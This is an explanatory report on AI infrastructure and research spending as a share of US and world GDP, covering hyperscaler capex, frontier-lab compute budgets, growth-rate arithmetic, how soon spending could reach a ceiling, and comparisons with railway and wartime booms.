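# The limits to growth in AI investment as a share of GDP, and what slower growth would do to AI progress

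## What counts as AI investment, and why its share of GDP matters

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips in data centres, and companies now spend enough on both to show up in national accounts. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2½ percent of gross domestic product, or roughly $840 billion a year. That is already a larger share of the economy than the telecom and fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. Some of this spending is not for AI, since companies bought servers long before ChatGPT. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculated that spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings averaged 1.3 percent of US output from 2009 to 2024, so roughly half of the present share is new.

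AI spending cannot keep doubling as a share of GDP, so at some point it will level off, meaning that it will stop growing faster than the economy. The open questions are when that will happen, what will cause it, and how much AI progress will slow afterwards. Extrapolating the recent trend in AI capabilities assumes that developers' computing power will keep multiplying and that someone will keep paying for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes this growth in computing power as the key physical trend behind frontier progress in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and says it cannot last unless the world economy changes fundamentally.

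### GDP, and what a share of it means

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a year. Only final goods and services are included, to avoid counting things twice, so the flour in a loaf of bread counts only as part of the loaf. GDP also equals the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government spending and net exports (exports minus imports), according to *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a glossary entry from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

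AI spending enters GDP in several ways. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) classes a personal ChatGPT subscription as consumption and a foreign firm's use of a US data centre as an export. A car maker's spending on AI is an intermediate input, which counts towards GDP only through the value of the cars. The national accounts have no single line for AI, so analysts have to estimate. Epoch AI adds together US computer purchases above their 2015–2022 trend, data-centre construction, and its own estimate for networking equipment. The result could be too high, because some of the extra computers may have nothing to do with AI, or too low, because companies may have cut their other computer purchases.

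AI investment equals 2½ percent of GDP, but it adds less than that to GDP because much of the spending goes to imports. If a US company buys $100 million of servers from a maker in Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, net exports fall by $100 million, and US GDP does not change. If the company spent the money instead on a building in Ohio, with local labour and materials, GDP would rise by the full amount. US companies import most of their AI hardware, which is why Furman finds that the boom has raised US output by much less than it cost.

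Comparing AI investment with GDP is still the right way to judge how long the growth can last, because income limits spending wherever the goods are made. The big technology companies build and sell all over the world, so either US or world GDP is a reasonable denominator. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, divide the worldwide capital spending of five US companies by US GDP, and warn that the ratio is approximate. The same spending is a much smaller share of world GDP, and a reader who mistakes one ratio for the other could easily be off by a factor of three or four.

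### Capital expenditure and the computers it leaves behind

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on things that last. The BEA definition, quoted in IMPLAN's *Capital Expenditures*, covers spending to acquire, add to or improve property, plant and equipment. In its survey of businesses, the US Census Bureau counts an item as capex if it belongs in an account that the company depreciates, or writes down over the item's useful life. This includes chips, buildings and transformers, but not salaries or electricity. An ordinary cloud bill doesn't count either, even if the cloud company had to buy chips to serve the customer.

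Most AI data centres belong to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the very large cloud and internet companies known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI measures their capex by adding cash payments for property and equipment to the value of new finance leases, which are long rentals that come close to purchases. Most of this money buys machines. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI training campus, and the property and its power infrastructure the rest.

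Capex is a flow, a quantity per year. The computers are a stock, which one counts on a given date. UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the international standard for national accounts, describes stocks as the accumulated result of earlier flows. Wachter and Wachter use the standard equation for capital, which in words is:

> next year's stock = this year's stock − what wears out + this year's investment

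A hypothetical company owns 100 units of computing power, retires a fifth of its stock each year and buys 40 new units every year. It owns 120 units after one year, 136 after two and about 149 after three. Its computing power grows by 20 percent, then 13, then 9, even though its purchases stay constant. Growth slows toward zero as the stock approaches 200 units, because at that size the company needs all 40 new units to replace the ones it retires.

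Computing power keeps growing for a time after spending levels off. According to Epoch AI, flat capex could go on enlarging the industry's stock for years. But a bigger stock needs more replacement, so a rising share of each year's capex replaces old equipment instead of adding to the stock. Epoch AI notes that this is why assets grow by less than capex in Microsoft's filings.

### Infrastructure investment and research spending

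AI infrastructure investment is yearly spending on data centres, AI chips, networking and their power supply, whatever the computers are used for. AI research spending is yearly spending on developing new models and methods. It covers researchers, data and research compute, which is the computing power developers use for experiments and training. The same chips can instead be used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or do work for them.

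A developer can move chips between research and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, a frontier lab (one of the developers of the most capable models), split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger part in 2024. When the split shifts this way, research compute grows more slowly than total compute. If a lab doubles its computing power from 100 units to 200 while research's share falls from 60 percent to 40, its research compute rises by a third, from 60 units to 80, and its inference compute triples, from 40 to 120.

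The frontier labs also don't use most of what the infrastructure boom builds. Epoch AI guesses that the five labs with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers and to recommender systems, the software that picks posts and advertisements for social media feeds. Advertising and customer demand could therefore drive a boom in infrastructure investment while research compute grew slowly. If total investment were flat, frontier labs could still increase their research compute by outbidding other users for existing chips, until they had most of them.

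Different companies also record the two kinds of spending. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. If Amazon buys chips and Anthropic rents them for an experiment, the purchase is infrastructure investment and the rent is research spending, so adding the two totals would count the same chips twice. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* explains that BEA includes research and development in investment, although companies normally book it as a running cost. A lab that trains a model on a rented cloud is therefore "investing" in the national accounts, as Carpinelli and colleagues show, without any capex of its own.

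Research compute is in turn much larger than the compute used for the final training run, the single run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to work such as trial experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the companies never released. The exact fractions are uncertain because the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins, but the final run was less than half of the spending in every case. The cost of training a released model is therefore a poor guide to what its developer spends on research.

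### Growth multiples and log rates

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. At 3× per year, 1 grows to 3, 9, 27 and then 81 after four years. Economies also grow exponentially, but by a smaller factor, such as 1.05 per year. People quote these rates as multiples or percentages, which are easy to confuse because 3× per year is growth of 200 percent, not 300.

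| Growth per year | In percent | Log rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 300% | 1.39 | 6 months |
| 3× | 200% | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 1.3× | 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| 1.05× | 5% | 0.05 | 14 years |

A useful way to compare two growth rates is by how long the slower one takes to match a year of growth at the faster one. This time, in years, is the ratio of their log rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. For example, if computing power grows 4× per year for some time and then 1.3× per year, the log rates are 1.39 and 0.26. Their ratio is about 5.3, so fourfold growth takes about 5.3 years at the slower rate. Dividing the multiples (about three) or the percentage increases (ten) doesn't give this time.

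Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Growth of 3× a year compounds to 9× over two years, and adding the yearly log rate of 1.10 to itself gives about 2.20, the natural logarithm of 9. This also lets us split growth into parts and work out how much each cause contributed. The log rate of computing power measures only computing power, and we need evidence to tell whether capabilities slow in the same proportion.

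### From spending to computing power

Computing power can grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more. How much computing a dollar buys is its price-performance, and the relation is an identity, true by definition:

> growth in computing power bought = growth in spending × improvement in price-performance

In a made-up example, a lab spends $1 billion on computing one year and $2 billion the next, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power in the second year. The lab then gets 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times the computing power. In natural logs, spending contributes 0.69 and price-performance 0.34 to total growth of 1.03, so spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth.

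If the lab's spending levels off and then rises only with an economy that grows 5 percent a year, its computing power still multiplies by 1.05 × 1.4 = 1.47 each year. The log growth rate falls from 1.03 to about 0.38, so the lab needs about 2.7 years to make the gain in computing power it used to make in one. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on how much of the earlier growth came from spending and on whether chips keep improving once spending grows more slowly.

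This identity describes the computing power that someone buys or rents in a year. The installed stock follows the equation for capital and lags behind, so after purchases slow down, the stock grows faster than purchases for some years. If "spending" includes buildings and power, price-performance has to cover them too, because a chip that does 1.4 times as much per dollar does not make the data centre around it cheaper to build.

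### From revenue to research

The other identity ties research to the size of the economy. Research intensity is a company's or sector's research spending divided by its revenue, and:

> AI research spending as a share of GDP = research intensity × AI revenue as a share of GDP

If AI companies had revenue worth 2 percent of GDP and spent 30 percent of it on research, their research spending would be 0.6 percent of GDP. To reach 1.2 percent, they would have to double their revenue as a share of GDP, double the share of revenue they spend on research, or raise both by smaller amounts.

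Both factors, the share of revenue spent on research and the ratio of revenue to GDP, have ceilings. A company funded only by its sales can spend at most all of its revenue on research, and in practice far less, because it must also pay for inference, staff and marketing. Revenue is limited relative to GDP because customers pay out of their own incomes. However, total revenue is not itself a share of GDP, because it can count the same spending twice. If a lab sells $100 of services to households and pays $60 of that to a cloud company, the two firms report $160 of sales, but households have bought only $100 of services. Counting only sales to customers outside the AI sector avoids this problem. Once neither factor is rising, research spending can grow no faster than GDP.

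Investors can let an AI company spend more than it earns for a time. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about twice its revenue, and that computing for research alone cost nearly as much as the company took in. Investors cover the gap in the hope of larger sales later, so research spending can climb steeply from a small base of revenue for as long as they expect those sales to arrive.

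## How large AI spending is today

Published estimates of AI investment in 2026 range from under 1 percent of US GDP to about 3 percent. The estimates differ mainly because some analysts count spending worldwide and others only in the United States, and because analysts differ on which computing spending to classify as AI.

### What the five largest buyers spend

The simplest way to measure AI spending is to add up what the biggest buyers report. Wachter and Wachter did this for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, using company accounts up to 2025, management forecasts for 2026 (analysts' forecasts for Microsoft) and their own estimates for 2027.

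| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| **Total** | **155** | **226** | **381** | **755** | **1,090** |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
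| Share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The total barely changed between 2022 and 2023, then grew by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. Under these forecasts it would roughly double in 2026 and grow by 44 percent in 2027, so growth would slow in 2027 even with a forecast of more than a trillion dollars.

The 2027 column is the least certain, because no company had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated it from signed contracts and similar evidence. Amazon's figure is based partly on the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to rent. Microsoft's is based partly on leases that it has signed but that have not yet started, which grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. The GDP figures are also projections, and assume growth of 3 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.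 If GDP grew by 5 percent instead, the 2027 share would be 3.2 percent rather than 3.4 percent.

Companies have raised their plans since then. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected in October 2026 to spend a combined $720–740 billion that year. Wachter and Wachter's figure for the same four was $690 billion. Amazon's and Alphabet's plans each rose by about $20 billion, while Microsoft's fell by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Adding Oracle's unchanged $65 billion brings the five-company total to about $795 billion, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, close to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $985 billion. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates rely on what the same companies tell investors.

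Other companies also build AI data centres. Wachter and Wachter put the 2025 capex of xAI and four "neoclouds", smaller firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing, at about $38 billion, which adds a tenth to the five-company total. This does not double-count spending, because hyperscalers record the rent they pay neoclouds as an operating expense rather than capex.

### Spending inside the United States

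US statistics give a much smaller number. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts AI investment at about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. This measure, from Epoch AI, excludes foreign sites and the computer purchases that would be expected from the earlier trend. Spending on all computing infrastructure, AI or not, was about 1.5 percent of GDP, up from an average of 0.7 percent in 2015–2022.

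A shorter summary on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent. This figure appears to cover all computing, because its starting point in the summary is 0.7 percent, the pre-boom average for all computing. The figure for AI alone is 0.8 percent.

That is a third of Wachter and Wachter's 2.4 percent for the same year. A few rough adjustments close most of the gap:

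| | $ billion a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies, forecast for all of 2026 | 755 | 2.4% |
| The same companies at their first-quarter pace | 600 | 1.9% |
| US part only, at 70 percent | 420 | 1.3% |
| After subtracting the US part of 2022 spending | 310 | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter | 250 | 0.8% |

The first adjustment is for timing. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four largest companies spent about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $210 billion in the third. Adding a quarter of Oracle's forecast gives an annual rate of about $600 billion for the period Epoch AI's estimate covers.

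Where the money is spent makes the largest difference. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of hyperscaler capex is spent in the United States, but nobody outside the companies knows the exact share. Microsoft said only that more than half of its planned $80 billion for the 2025 financial year would go to the United States, as Carpinelli and colleagues note. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports an analysis by the research firm TS Lombard, which estimates that the United States accounts for more than 80 percent of worldwide spending on AI infrastructure.

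Some capex also has nothing to do with AI. Wachter and Wachter mention warehouses, logistics, offices and older cloud services, and use 2022 capex of $155 billion as their pre-boom level. Subtracting that amount is a crude correction, because non-AI spending may have grown since. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company invested in the third quarter of 2026.

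Companies also count leases differently, which makes the totals harder to compare. If Microsoft took a ten-year finance lease on a data centre worth $10 billion, it would record the full $10 billion at the start, because it counts new finance leases as capex. Meta counts the repayments, so it would record roughly $1 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle would record nothing in the figures that Wachter and Wachter use, which cover only cash purchases for those companies. Wachter and Wachter consider these differences small next to the growth in spending, which is fair for now, but they could matter more as companies lease more. Meta, for example, is paying for only 20 percent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings. US construction statistics should include the full cost of these projects, while Meta's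 capex leaves out most of it.

Estimates of US AI spending for all of 2026 range from 1.8 to 3.5 percent of GDP. TS Lombard's is about 2 percent, and Goldman Sachs's is 1.8 percent, according to the news aggregator AskFuzz. Furman's 2½ percent is higher because it includes all computers and communications equipment, whether or not they relate to AI. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* reaches 3.5 percent by adding more than $750 billion a year of software development, only part of which relates to AI.

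The share is smaller still when worldwide AI spending is compared with world GDP. Epoch AI describes worldwide AI capex as approaching $1 trillion a year, and clawdbytes (2026), summarizing that work, puts this at nearly 1 percent of world GDP.

The worldwide total of about $800 billion is more useful for judging how long the growth can last, while Epoch AI's figure of 0.8 percent is more useful for judging how much AI has changed investment within the United States.

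### Why the boost to growth is smaller

Imported servers add nothing to US GDP, and investment contributes to GDP growth only when it rises. If AI investment rises from 1.0 to 1.6 percent of GDP in a year, and two-thirds of the increase is spent on imported servers, US output rises by only 0.2 percent. If investment then stays at the same level for a year, it adds nothing to growth.

Carpinelli and colleagues measured how much imports offset the contribution of technology investment, including software, to US GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualised rate of 104 percent, and imports of computers and peripherals grew at 236 percent. Technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to annualised GDP growth that quarter before imports were subtracted, and almost 0.3 points afterwards. Net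 of imports, it added 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. It accounted for about a fifth of US growth over the nine months, and consumer spending contributed more than it did in every quarter.

The imports are so large because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American but has its chips made in Asia, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad. Mexico and Vietnam were the main sources of imported servers. Subtracting all of these imports may remove slightly too much, since part of the price of a foreign-made chip designed by an American company is profit on American design work. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that US statistics may miss some of that profit.

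Headlines about AI "driving" the economy are often based on figures that don't subtract imports. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that technology investment equaled 50.2 percent of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but did not subtract imports, so this figure is not comparable with Carpinelli and colleagues' one-fifth.

### What frontier labs spend on research

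Research takes much less money than infrastructure, and outsiders have had to estimate the amounts from press reports and stock-market filings. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu, and about $2 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports used by Epoch AI, which counts that spending as research compute. Epoch AI estimated another $2.7 billion for inference from Anthropic's reported profit margin on sales. The same analysis covers two much smaller Chinese developers, using their published accounts.

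| | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Research's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell to about half in 2025 as the company gained customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers. The share spent on serving customers appears to have fallen from 40 percent in 2025, but the fall may not be real because the figures for the two years come from different kinds of source. Still, there is no sign that serving customers was crowding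 out research at Anthropic in that period.

Final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run by dividing the number of operations it needed by the speed at which the chips worked, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, and falls to about 12 percent if the training costs exclude its family of video models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

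Compute spending has been growing faster at the labs than at the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the growth at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Sacra, which researches private technology companies. These growth rates cover research and inference together, so research compute alone could be growing faster or slower.

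Some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic bought much of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which the company describes in its filing as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's bill. When a lab pays more for each hour of chip time, its spending grows faster than its computing power, so a 4× increase in spending buys less than a 4× increase in computing power for research and inference.

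The labs' spending has also exceeded recent expectations. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If Anthropic's fourth quarter costs at least as much as its third, the two companies will spend close to $80 billion.

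### A rough estimate of research spending in 2026

No lab or agency publishes a total for spending on frontier AI research, but these figures allow a rough estimate covering OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

If research takes 40 to 60 percent of OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill, OpenAI spends $20–30 billion on research compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the year will probably be around $30 billion. If between half and two-thirds of that goes to research, Anthropic spends $15–20 billion on research compute.

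Research compute spending at the other three labs is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that together they used about 9 percent more computing power than OpenAI and Anthropic combined at the end of 2025. If that ratio had held, and the three labs had paid the same prices and devoted the same share to research, their research compute would cost about $47 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to other companies, and Google and Meta own their hardware and so don't pay a cloud company's profit margin. A central guess of $35 billion, with a range from $20 billion to $50 billion, allows for this.

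AI companies also pay for researchers and data, in addition to compute. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of that was research and development, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). OpenAI's total compute budget that year was around $17 billion, and research used about half of it, so the ratio of total research spending to research compute spending was more than two. At Anthropic the ratio was at most 1.7, assuming that all the spending Epoch AI lists under staff went to research. Compute costs have since tripled or quadrupled, and salaries have probably not kept up, so the estimate uses a ratio of 1.2 to 1.7.

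| Rough estimate for 2026, $ billion | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research compute | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Anthropic, research compute | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, research compute | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Multiplier for researchers and data | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| **AI research spending** | **65** | **110** | **170** |
| **Share of US GDP** | **0.2%** | **0.35%** | **0.55%** |

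The low and high columns show the totals if every guess is wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well within that range. The weakest part is the row for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes up nearly half of the central estimate for compute and is not based on any company's accounts.

Final training runs would be a small part of the total. If they take 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the five labs will spend roughly $8–18 billion on them in 2026, or at most 0.06 percent of US GDP.

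American companies, universities and government agencies spend about 3.5 percent of GDP on research and development of every kind. The five labs' research spending equals about a tenth of that, with a range of 6 to 16 percent. Some of that spending falls outside the US total, since Google DeepMind, for one, does much of its work in London. The labs' research spending is also about a seventh of what the five hyperscalers are investing this year, though part of that investment buys the chips the labs rent.

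## How soon a rising share of GDP meets a ceiling

How soon AI investment must level off depends mainly on how fast it outgrows the economy. Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will be 3.4 percent of US GDP in 2027. If GDP grows 3 percent a year after that and AI spending doubles every year, AI's share of GDP rises by a factor of about 1.94 (2 ÷ 1.03) each year. If spending instead keeps growing at 1.44× a year, the rate estimated for 2027, and GDP growth is the same, the share rises by a factor of about 1.40 each year.

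| AI investment as a share of US GDP | Spending doubles every year | Spending grows 1.44× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 2028 | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| 2029 | 12.8% | 6.6% |
| 2030 | 24.9% | 9.3% |
| 2031 | 48.3% | 13.0% |
| 2032 | 93.9% | 18.2% |

All US private fixed investment, which includes new homes, offices, factories, machinery and software, will come to about $5.7 trillion in 2027, or 17.6 percent of GDP. AI spending would reach that share in about two and a half years if it doubled every year, and in about five if it grew 44 percent a year. If it kept doubling, it would reach 94 percent of GDP by 2032.

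### The general formula

Let *s* be the present share of GDP, *c* the ceiling, *g* the yearly multiple of spending and *n* the yearly multiple of GDP. After *t* years the share is *s* × (*g*/*n*)^*t*. Setting that equal to *c* and solving for *t* gives:

> years to the ceiling = ln(*c*/*s*) ÷ (ln *g* − ln *n*)

If spending doubles every year, dividing ln(17.6/3.4) = 1.64 by ln 2 − ln 1.03 = 0.66 gives the two and a half years above.

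The date when spending reaches the ceiling depends only on the logarithm of the ceiling, so people can disagree widely about the ceiling and still get similar dates. Doubling the ceiling adds about one year if spending doubles every year, and about two years if it grows 1.44× a year.

| Ceiling, as a share of US GDP | Years for total investment, from 3.4%, at 2× | Years for total investment, from 3.4%, at 1.44× | Years for research spending, from 0.3%, at 3× |
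|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 17.6% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 5.1 | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The last column covers AI research spending alone. It starts at an illustrative 0.3 percent of GDP, close to the rough estimate for 2026, and grows 3× a year, as OpenAI's compute spending has. This starting share is eleven times smaller than that of total investment, but at that pace research makes up the difference in 2.3 years. It would pass 17.6 percent of GDP in less than four years.

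Research spending would run into another limit first, because much of it pays for the use of chips that infrastructure investment has bought. If research spending tripled every year while infrastructure investment grew 1.44× a year, research would overtake infrastructure in a little over three years, when each was about 10 percent of GDP. Labs could hardly spend more on research than the whole world spends on AI data centres, so before then either growth in research spending would have to slow or growth in infrastructure investment would have to speed up.

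Measuring against world GDP instead makes the starting share about a quarter as large. By the formula, that adds two years to the time before the share reaches the ceiling if spending doubles annually, and four if it grows 1.44× a year.

Once spending growth slows, its rate affects the timing much more than the level of the ceiling does. At 1.2× a year, total investment would take about 11 years to rise from 3.4 to 17.6 percent of GDP, and at 1.1× it would take 25. Faster economic growth would also delay the ceiling, but it would have to be extraordinary to delay it by much. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI eventually raises expected growth to about 7 percent a year, and using that rate from 2027 adds only about two months to the doubling path and about seven months to the 1.44× path. If AI made GDP grow 30 percent a year, the 1.44× path would take 16 years to reach the ceiling, but the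 doubling path would still take less than four.

These figures assume that spending grows at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling, then stops outgrowing GDP. A gradual slowdown is more likely. If the gap between the log growth rates of spending and GDP shrinks steadily to zero, its average is half its starting value, so the share takes twice as long to reach the same ceiling. That would be about five years instead of two and a half, or ten instead of five, but growth would start slowing immediately. The formula gives the longest that a given growth rate can last, and spending could level off sooner or later than that.

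### How large earlier booms became

Nobody knows what the ceiling is, but past investment booms and national projects give some idea of how much countries have been willing to spend. Van Nieuwerburgh calculated averages for several American booms in a March 2026 draft and had revised two of them by September (EconoTimes, *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, 2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, collected other figures in a 2024 essay, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (Situational Awareness). The world war figures come from *Just how much are we spending on AI*, a post on Tunguz, a venture capitalist's blog, and are the least reliable in the table.

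| | Average share of GDP | Share in a peak year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1841–50 | about 4% | – | Situational Awareness |
| US railways, 1865–90 or 1870–90 | 2.2–2.4% | 6.0% (1870) | Van Nieuwerburgh; EconoTimes; Tunguz |
| US electrification, 1905–25 | 1.1% | – | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| US interstate highways, 1956–73 | 1.6% | 2.0% (1964) | Van Nieuwerburgh; Tunguz |
| US telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8–1.1% | 1.2–1.5% | Van Nieuwerburgh; EconoTimes; Tunguz; Wachter and Wachter |
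| Manhattan Project and Apollo, each | – | 0.4% | Situational Awareness |
| US, First World War | – | 12.3% (1918) | Tunguz |
| US, Second World War | – | 37.8% (1944) | Tunguz |

The British figure totals about 40 percent of one year's GDP, spread over ten years. The table omits America's canal boom, but Van Nieuwerburgh ranks it below the 3.63 percent of GDP a year projected for AI.

These figures are rough. According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh told an interviewer that the historical figures were compiled on different bases, and that the railway average may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) puts Apollo's annual cost at 2.2 percent of GDP, more than five times the 0.4 percent in the table. The higher figure is probably Apollo's share of the federal budget, since federal spending in the mid-1960s was a little under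 a fifth of GDP, which makes 0.4 percent of GDP about 2.2 percent of federal spending.

Apollo and the Manhattan Project are better compared with spending on AI research than with spending on all AI infrastructure. The central estimate for research spending at the five largest labs in 2026 is 0.35 percent of GDP, already close to what either project cost at its peak. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* concluded that a US national project could complete a training run by the end of 2027 that, at the usual growth in compute, would not be possible until the end of the decade. The project would cost a smaller share of GDP each year than NASA did during Apollo. So a government could easily afford to outspend today's labs on research.

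Railways are the most useful infrastructure precedent. None of these privately funded booms averaged more than about 4 percent of GDP in peacetime, and the highest single-year figure is 6 percent. If 6 percent were also the limit for AI investment, it would rise from 3.4 percent to that limit in under a year if it doubled annually, or in 1.7 years if it grew 1.44× a year. However, the 3.4 percent includes spending outside the United States. If about 70 percent of the money is spent domestically, as Epoch AI assumes, the American share is about 2.4 percent of GDP, equal to the railway average.

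An economy can devote much more than 6 percent of GDP to a single purpose, as the war years show. Governments did so through taxes, rationing and borrowing. According to Situational Awareness, the United States borrowed more than 60 percent of a year's GDP during the Second World War. The essay also says China has invested more than 40 percent of its GDP for two decades, though that covers every kind of investment. Private investors cannot ration anyone's consumption, so AI investment could approach wartime levels only with a government programme or extraordinary profits. A peacetime ceiling between 5 and 15 percent of US GDP seems more plausible, but there is little evidence for any particular number.

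Railways also show that a network can keep growing long after its boom. Wachter and Wachter consider the railway era the closest analogue to the AI buildout. They report that US track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890, or about 7.5 percent a year, and then to a peak of 254,000 in 1916, or 1.7 percent a year. The comparison is imperfect because track lasts for decades and AI chips do not. In their model, AI capital loses a quarter of its value every year, so companies would have to keep spending heavily just to maintain what they had built.

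### A projection from planned data centres

Another approach is to add up what developers plan to build. Van Nieuwerburgh starts with the cost of a 200-megawatt campus: about $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. The total is $8.2 billion, or about $41 billion per gigawatt.

In the September 2026 version of the projection, developers complete 183 GW of new US capacity by 2032 and another 118 GW later. This requires about $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. At a constant $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion, so the other $2.8 trillion must be early spending on projects that open after 2032. The March draft projected $8.2 trillion of investment for 200 GW, an average of 2.8 percent of GDP a year. The increase appears to come from counting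 spending on unfinished projects.

Many planned data centres never open, and the projection allows for this. In its central case, developers abandon a further 226.9 GW, or 43 percent of all the capacity in the model, EconoTimes reports. If they abandoned more, investment would be lower. The projection depends on developers' plans and on assumptions about which of them succeed, and it doesn't test whether the economy could support more investment.

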